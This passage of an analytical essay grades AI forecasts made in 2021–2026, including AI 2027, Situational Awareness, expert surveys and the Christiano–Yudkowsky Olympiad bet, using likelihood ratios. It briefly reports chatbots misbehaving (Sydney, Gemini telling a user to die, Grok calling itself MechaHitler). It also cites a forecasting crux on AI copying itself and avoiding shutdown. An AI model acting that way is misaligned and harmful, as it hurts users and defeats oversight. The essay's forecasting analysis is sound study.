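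*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is another well-known statement of the fast view and has a similar record. Two years later, three of its eight main predictions were on track: AI outpacing college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in compute and algorithms, and a huge rise in investment, which went further than he had predicted. He was wrong that openly available models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind and far cheaper. A defender could point out that the very best models are still proprietary, but his policy advice depends on the whole prediction. Nobody could yet grade the four predictions that matter most to his argument: AGI by 2027, a government AGI project, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

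### The AI Digest survey

In the AI Digest survey, 421 members of the public forecast how AI would progress in 2025. They came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they leaned heavily towards expecting fast progress. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

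Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column below divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a value above 1 means the forecasters underestimated the gain.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
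| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The five ratios average about 1.15, and two forecasts were almost exactly right. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate. It was too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores at hacking. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, as it was in AI 2027. Some respondents answered before the organizers updated the starting scores to include OpenAI's o3 model, which probably made their forecasts lower.

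The revenue forecast was too low by almost a factor of two. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024 rather than the total at the end of that year, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have brought revenue to only about $19 billion.

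The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by.

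### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for their excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. Most of the panel's forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) fall far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time.

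One of the panel's forecasts failed within weeks. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

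The panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey ended.

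Todd (2026) makes the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the most mistaken, with AI experts somewhat better but still expecting slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but several were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his account the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked about right in October.

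AI 2027's central trajectory, which received the multiplier of 1.04, predicts a horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If Todd's forecast of six hours is right, that prediction will be 20 times too high, although long horizons are getting difficult to measure.

Todd took his forecasts from an article he wrote in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, from the LEAP questions he answered after joining the panel that August, and from other surveys and public statements. He didn't draw them from a list fixed in advance. The institute did write the LEAP questions beforehand, which helps, but Todd discusses only a few.

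Grading forecasts in October, before the year ends, also biases the results toward finding forecasts that were too low. If a forecast says AI will score 32% by December, a higher score in June shows that it was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may well be too high, and it doesn't yet count as a miss. This bias can't explain the enormous gap on FrontierMath, but it should make readers a little wary of the claim about "almost everyone".

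Todd says the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who read "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Musk's claim, at least, is hard to describe as slightly too optimistic. But the ledger collects the most prominent claims and counts near misses as failures, so its 20% isn't a fair average either.

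### Capability, revenue and the wider economy

Customers paid AI companies far more than most forecasters expected, including those who leaned towards expecting fast progress. Even AI 2027 forecast too little revenue for September 2026. These figures don't fit the view that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its economic effects. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saying something close to that view, that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

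Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who had predicted the same, finds that they were right. This is compatible with the revenue boom, because the two young companies' $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, which is still a small share but more than the 4% most forecasters expected.

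The accuracy of the forecasts varied by subject. Forecasts of test scores were close or too low, forecasts of AI companies' revenue were mostly much too low, and forecasts of little change in the wider economy were right. AI 2027 and the AI Digest respondents both predicted more public concern than the surveys found. The records therefore offer evidence both to people who expect slow adoption (GDP) and to people who expect fast progress (FrontierMath).

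### When nearly everyone errs in the same direction

Todd attributes much of his error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would continue. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Others probably did something similar. If so, the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons largely share a cause and shouldn't count as three independent errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it most.

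When both sides make the same error, it is mainly a reason for both to change their forecasts. Suppose that at the start of 2025 one person expected AGI in 7 years and another in 20, and that both assumed the same rate of progress. Progress then turns out to be 25% faster than they assumed. If everything else in their reasoning stays the same, the first should now expect AGI after 5.6 years, in 2030, and the second after 16, at the start of 2041. The second forecast moves by four years and the first by less than a year and a half, but they are still more than a decade apart because the two people never disagreed about the rate of progress. Someone who expects AGI late because of slow adoption might not have to change their date at all.

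The less mistaken side earns some trust, but how much depends on how the two sides spread their probabilities, which few of them wrote down in enough detail. Suppose one forecaster expects a score of 30% and another 40%, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 20 points, and the result is 90%. The likelihood ratio is about 4 to 1 in favor of the second, even though both considered the result very unlikely. If each had instead reserved a 10% chance that their whole approach was wrong and spread it evenly over all possible scores, the ratio would be only about 1.5 to 1. Sensible forecasters leave some probability for surprises, so the smaller ratio is probably more accurate.

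In Epoch AI's survey analysis, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, and the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The results on those questions, at least, give readers no reason to shift trust from either group to the other.

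The LEAP panelists have started revising their views in the way this reasoning suggests. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they twice rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' median date for an AI with an eight-hour time horizon is now 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

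## Predictions that both sides made

Several of *AI 2027*'s best-known successes were predictions that people with the slow view also made, or would have made if asked. The closest slow-view counterpart is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published the same month. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they weren't predicting that AI would stop improving or that nobody would use it. But their essay is mostly argument, while *AI 2027* is a story, and readers tend to credit a shared prediction to whoever described it more vividly.

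### Five outcomes in 2025

Neither side gave probabilities for the outcomes in this table, so the figures are rough estimates of what each would have said in April 2025. A ratio above 1 favors the fast view.

| Outcome in 2025 | Fast view (own estimate) | Slow view (own estimate) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents were impressive but unreliable | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| AI personal assistants struggled to find users | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
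| Coding agents spread ahead of other agents | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Companies trained models to follow a written specification | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| AI helped AI researchers with coding but not much else | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 |

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the agents of 2025 to do well in hand-picked examples and badly in practice. Narayanan made much the same point to the World Bank in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. He described a big gap between models and products, and warned that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Unreliability is one of his reasons for expecting slow adoption, so he probably expected it at least as confidently as Kokotajlo and colleagues did.

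Narayanan seems to have been more confident about personal assistants. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls an interview in which he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would advertise such assistants but few people would use them. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, but the product had trouble attracting users. Both sides were right, but a popular assistant would have counted more heavily against Narayanan, favoring the fast view by 4 to 1 on the estimates above.

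The spread of coding agents is the only outcome in the table that favors the fast view. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Narayanan's slides also show coding as an early use of AI. His example of an AI product is a code editor, and his example of early adoption is people making simple apps with AI. He may well have expected less growth than this. If he would have given the outcome only a 50% chance, the ratio rises to 1.8.

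Lifland and Kokotajlo call the passage about written specifications "an easy one". Its likelihood ratio is 1 because anyone who followed the industry would have made the same prediction.

The last outcome is how much AI helps with AI research. In the scenario, the leading company has a model by late 2025 that is "great at helping with AI research". Lifland and Kokotajlo found that real models helped a lot with coding and less with the rest of the research, though they point out that they never predicted AI would be great at all of it. Erdil had doubted that AI would speed up research much, so what happened fits his expectations somewhat better.

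Multiplying the first four ratios gives 0.95, so those four correct predictions should barely change a reader's confidence in either view. Including the fifth lowers the product to about 0.55, or nearly 2 to 1 in favor of the slow view. This is still weak evidence, because the estimates are rough and the outcomes overlap (unreliable agents make poor personal assistants).

A wrong prediction can be equally uninformative. The scenario depicted no incidents in 2025 as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaving under the name Sydney, or Google's Gemini telling a user to die. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, partly because of what users had written to it. Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible counterexample, but someone who expects slow adoption probably had no more reason to expect it than they did.

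### What the two teams agreed to expect

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They failed, and say they were all quite surprised. Carlini then drafted a list of what the two sides agreed on, and their five main authors, who do not include Alexander and Dean, all worked on it with him. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published the result in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

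Most of the agreement between the two teams concerns the period before "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, faster and cheaper. Until then, both teams expect AI to be a normal technology. They predict that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another. They also expect that when AI takes over part of AI research, other parts will hold up the work, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. Both teams agree that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

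They also agreed on some expectations for the next few years:

- AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

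The first two expectations are worded so loosely that almost nothing could contradict them. Both sides think it "possible" that AI will master the benchmarks, and none of the authors would be very surprised if it still couldn't book a flight. Two people can agree that something is possible when one gives it a 20% chance and the other 80%, so some of the agreement may come from leaving out the numbers. The agreement on the third expectation also obscures a difference of this kind. The AI 2027 authors say they agree with it "only barely", since their medians for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

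The expectation about science is firmer and has held up poorly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems and the forecaster thought the prediction had failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. The word "independently" in the joint forecast still leaves some room to defend it, but not much. Both teams should lose some credit for this forecast, and the more confident team should lose more, but the essay doesn't give the probabilities needed to work out how much.

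The two teams disagree most about what near-term results mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but describes it as smaller. It treats some tests, such as the machine learning problems in RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. It predicts that AI's unreliability will plausibly go away within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. A high score in 2026 can't settle the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected high scores too.

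They also disagree about whether a company can build strong AGI in a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long cycle of use and correction in the real world, which would limit the pace. The AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this the biggest disagreement between them, and puts the start of the self-improvement loop 2 to 10 years away. Forecasts for 2025 could hardly test that claim. The joint essay ends by calling for measures that could show earlier which future is coming, and its authors said they were working on some.

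### The Olympiad bet

Christiano had run into the same difficulty four years earlier. In late 2021, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a sudden takeoff that probably kills everyone, debated how AI would develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the arguments. Yudkowsky mainly compared AI to human evolution, in which a brain a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make AI useful and so will improve it gradually. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

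Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including breaks in measurable trends, the sources of AI profits and the size of AI labs. Yudkowsky thought the basic problem was that his own story looked like business as usual until the end began, and that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but replied that if they did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't later point out how much the world looked like his description. The same objection applies to anyone who cites AI 2027's forecast of bungling agents as evidence for the fast view.

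Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, including the world economy doubling in four years, before the world ended, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend the $10 trillion until after people had faced the risk of losing control of AI. He was happy to bet on the doubling, but saw that Yudkowsky had almost no way to win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case the money would be of little use.

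Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at least once from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky offered no number for that.

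Taking Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, a gold medal favors him by a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 in Christiano's favor, or about an eighth of a bit. If 16% was the right probability, a bet like this produces only about 0.05 bits on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take nearly 90 of them. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether civilization would get any warning of its end, but their forecasts on this question were only eight percentage points apart, and both expected no gold medal.

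In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. They solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, the hardest. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, was priced at 45% shortly before. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market paid out to yes bettors.

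People disagreed about how much the medal showed. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) treats it as a big deal because general-purpose language models won it without tools, but says the bet itself was less clear-cut, since Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were within existing systems' known abilities. Google's Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad by May. The contest was also unusually easy, so the same models might have missed gold in another year. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) calculated that it was the first in 20 years with five problems at or below a moderate difficulty rating. Christiano had allowed for this in 2022, noting that four attempts gave AI a good chance of meeting an easy set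 of problems.

Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, and he treated both as separate from the bit of credit to Yudkowsky's judgment. He said the changes should be smaller if AI won in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. Even a smaller change seems generous for takeoff, because he said in the same post that the gold medal question had little to do with trends, continuous progress in crowded fields or deep facts about intelligence.

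Christiano first wrote that anyone who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable. Christiano agreed that it would be fine not to change much, since each of them had thought about the question for only a few hours and it was an imperfect test of their wider views. Just before the 2025 contest, he added that his first guesses had been far lower than 8%, and that he had raised them within a week after looking at old problems, not in response to any progress in AI. He called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and said it wasn't really about forecasting AI.

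### Searching for better questions

Christiano and Yudkowsky were busy and arguing online, so a more organized search might have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, in which 22 people spent eight weeks looking for questions that would bring their views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results. Half the participants were "concerned", all of them specialists recommended by staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy, or by others in the effective altruism community. The other half were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

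The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4, not because of anything the skeptics had said. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

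Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which make up most of the scorecards for 2025 and 2026, didn't seem to be strong cruxes.

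Part of the reason is mathematical. If two people give an event the same probability, neither should expect its outcome to narrow their disagreement on average, because any narrowing if it happens is offset by widening if it doesn't. A good crux therefore has to be a near-term question they already disagree on, and such questions were hard to find.

The gap is also large. Moving from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, or nearly eight bits. As an example of a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a skeptic who would move from 1% to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance occurred, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. The same ratio would move the median skeptic from 0.12% to only about 0.4%, and four independent results of this strength in the same direction would still leave that skeptic at about 15%.

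The groups mostly agreed about how likely AI was to become powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

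This was a small group, and the organizers chose people who strongly disagreed, so the 5% may not apply to other disputes about AI. The figure probably understates how far events by 2030 can settle disagreements about the speed of AI progress, since someone who expects strong AGI in 2028 will find out fairly soon whether they were right. It is more relevant to claims about an AI takeover, which the participants were forecasting. The organizers also didn't measure how the cruxes were related, so nobody knows how much several together would close the gap.

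### Views that the shared predictions count against

A supporter of either side could reply that a shared success still counts against everyone who predicted something else. This is correct, and it can matter a lot to a reader who took those other views seriously. Suppose a reader gives one-third each to the fast view, the slow view and the view that AI is about to stall. Then something happens that had a probability of 0.9 under the fast view, 0.8 under the slow view and 0.2 under the stall view. The reader should now give 47% to the fast view, 42% to the slow view and 11% to a stall. The fast view has gained 14 points and the slow view nine, all from the stall view.

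A second independent result of the same kind raises the probability of the fast view to 54% and the slow view to 43%, leaving under 3% for a stall. After that, the fast view's probability can rise only if the slow view's falls, and each further result still favors the fast view by just 0.9 to 0.8. A reader who had already ruled out a stall would not see the early gains that came from the stall's falling probability.

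One such view was that the AI boom would collapse. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus, describes a bet in which Remmelt would win $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and lose $5,000 if it didn't. A crash required two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter with less than $8.5 billion of data-center revenue at NVIDIA. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had revenue at a combined rate of $100 billion a year, so the conditions for a crash were not close to being met. But the odds of the bet imply only a one-in-six chance of a crash. Someone who believed exactly that gave a five-in-six chance of no crash, so the outcome favors a person who was certain there would be no crash over them by only 1.2 to 1. The boom is stronger evidence against people who were sure it would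 collapse.

Another prediction was that AI would need decades to reach abilities it now has. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast in July 2021 was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2043. A year later, the median was 2029. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a much easier mathematics test by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The gold medal is much stronger evidence against views like these than against Christiano's 8% estimate. It is little evidence against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change even if AI masters the tests.

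Some people expected much faster progress than either side did. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews named predictions about that year and finds that most overestimated AI's abilities, although people who make bold near-term predictions are more likely to be optimists. For example, Musk forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2025, and the unreliable agents of that year are good evidence that he was wrong. *AI 2027* and Narayanan both correctly predicted that agents would be unreliable.

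## Forecasts that something will not happen by a given date

People who predicted that superhuman AI would not arrive in 2025 were right. Such predictions, which skeptics often count as forecasting successes, usually deserve little credit, because most people who expect fast AI progress also expected no superhuman AI that year. Someone who knows nothing about AI could have made the same prediction every January and been right every time so far. These predictions are much more informative when they fail, as some prominent ones did in 2026.

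### What one quiet year shows

Suppose an event is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it. If its median date is m years away, this formula gives the chance of n quiet years, meaning years in which the event does not happen:

probability of n quiet years = 2^(−n/m)

The probability that the event does not happen within a year is 0.79 on a fast view with a median of 3 years, and 0.986 on a slow view with a median of 50 years. One year without the event therefore favors the slow view by only 1.24 to 1.

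The probability that the event arrives in the first year is 0.206 under the fast view and 0.014 under the slow view. Its arrival that year would therefore favor the fast view by about 15 to 1. It would take more than 12 years without the event to favor the slow view as strongly.

| Quiet years | Ratio in favor of the slow view | Probability of the slow view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 55% |
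| 2 | 1.54 | 61% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 90% |
| 14 | 21 | 95% |

A year without the event is slight evidence against the fast view, and the strength of that evidence hardly depends on the date the slow view predicts. The likelihood ratio is 1.22 for a slow view with a median of 20 years, close to Erdil's, and 1.26 for someone certain that the event will never happen. One such year therefore barely helps distinguish between twenty years, fifty years and never.

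### Forecasts that concentrate on one year

Few people think the yearly chance of superhuman AI is constant, and a forecast that puts most of its probability in one year is much easier to refute. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 60% in 2027, and 35% later or never. If it does not arrive in 2026, the evidence favors the slow view, with its 50-year median, over this forecast by only 1.04 to 1. If it does not arrive in 2027 either, the ratio for the two years rises to 2.8 to 1. That ratio would be about 19 to 1 if the forecaster had put 90% on 2027 and left 5% for later or never.

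Real forecasts often have a peak without being this concentrated. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two AGI forecasts from prediction platforms that peaked in or around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. If TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, that will favor the slow view over Kokotajlo's forecast by just 1.3 to 1, because that forecast gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then.

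The November 2026 forecast from the AI 2027 team is easier to test because it gives SAR more than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If there is no such slowdown and 2027 ends without SAR, the odds should shift toward the slow view by a factor of about 2 or more. That would be only about one bit of evidence, but over three times as much as a quiet year provides under the constant-chance fast view.

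### A list of denials for 2027

Lists of things AI will not do by a given date tend to mix predictions that a rival forecaster would dispute with predictions that nearly everyone accepts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) makes about 20 predictions for the end of 2027 in response to *AI 2027*. Lunt, a programmer, published them so that a later claim to have been right would count.

Kokotajlo took the list mostly as a claim that timelines are longer than 2027, and replied that "we actually all agree on that". He asked Lunt by what year there was a 50% chance of a superhuman coder. This is an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Lunt answered 2050, but called the figure so uncertain as to be essentially worthless. Kokotajlo's median was 2029.

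If each forecast assumed a constant yearly chance of a superhuman coder, matched to these medians, then having none by the end of 2027 would favor Lunt's forecast by only about 1.4 to 1. Lunt also doubted that a superhuman coder would arrive within ten years of 2027. If there is still none at the end of 2036, the ratio will be roughly 5 to 1.

Lifland also agreed with most of the list, since AI 2027's timeline had always been faster than his median forecast. He gave a few items less than a 50% chance. He thought AI might already be able to tell novel, funny jokes, and he doubted, without much confidence, that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau in large language models. Lunt would deserve more credit if these predictions proved right, but they are hard to grade because there is no agreed test for whether a joke is novel and funny or a plateau is broadly acknowledged. The plateau prediction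 looks wrong so far, given how fast FrontierMath scores rose in 2026.

The two sides can also start to disagree about a prediction before its date arrives. Lunt predicted that AI would not have fully automated AI research by the end of 2027. The AI 2027 authors agreed in 2025, but they now expect SAR, which is very close to full automation, by then. If Lunt is right, that will be weak evidence against their 2025 forecast and considerably stronger evidence against their 2026 one.

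Lunt predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still not be making important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and Lifland, on the other side, agreed. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction has already failed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

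The proof also weakens Lunt's main reason for the other predictions. Lunt distinguished shallow thinking, such as recall and arithmetic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. Lunt argued that language models are bad at deep thinking because of how they are built. GPT-3 is up to 49,152 units wide but has only 96 layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing each word or part of a word. Lunt compared a model that reasons in writing to a person who can write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything else about the problem.

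Kokotajlo replied that a person who trained for years under those conditions would learn to think through the text, and that the first superhuman coder needn't be efficient. Another commenter called the comparison wrong because a model keeps its internal representations of earlier text and uses them for each new word. Lunt could still argue that Alpöge supplied the deep thinking, since Alpöge describes guiding the approach until near the end, when Claude pulled far ahead. That argument is harder to make for the other open problems AI had solved by October 2026. Todd puts their number in the hundreds.

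### Denials about famous mathematics problems

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. Six were still open in mid-2026. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to another of the six, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate.

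The survey's wording makes the forecast look slightly different, though no better. The survey belongs to a series that AI Impacts runs, and 1,580 researchers took part in 2024 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the previous year's edition asked when solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, would be "feasible". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

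Each person answered questions about only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people gave dates for each task. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The result for the mathematics problems was 27 years, or about 2050, which is not the median respondent's answer. If the 2024 survey used the same method, its date of 2054 also comes from an averaged curve, probably based on about 140 people's answers.

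The survey's results also depended on how it asked its questions. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and half gave years for fixed probabilities. The 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. A date from this survey could therefore easily be off by a factor of two, but that doesn't explain how a task expected to take about 30 years took less than two. The definition of "feasible" makes the error slightly larger, because a task becomes feasible before anyone has finished it.

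Several later forecasts were also low. The table converts each into a rough chance that the event would happen by the end of 2026, assuming the same chance each year.

| Forecast | What had to happen | Stated probability | Rough chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solving such a problem becomes feasible | 50% by about 2054 | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 60% by 2040 | 7% |
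| Metaculus forecasters, June 2026 | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | 50% by December 2035 | 4% |
| Top human and AI superforecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% | 5% |

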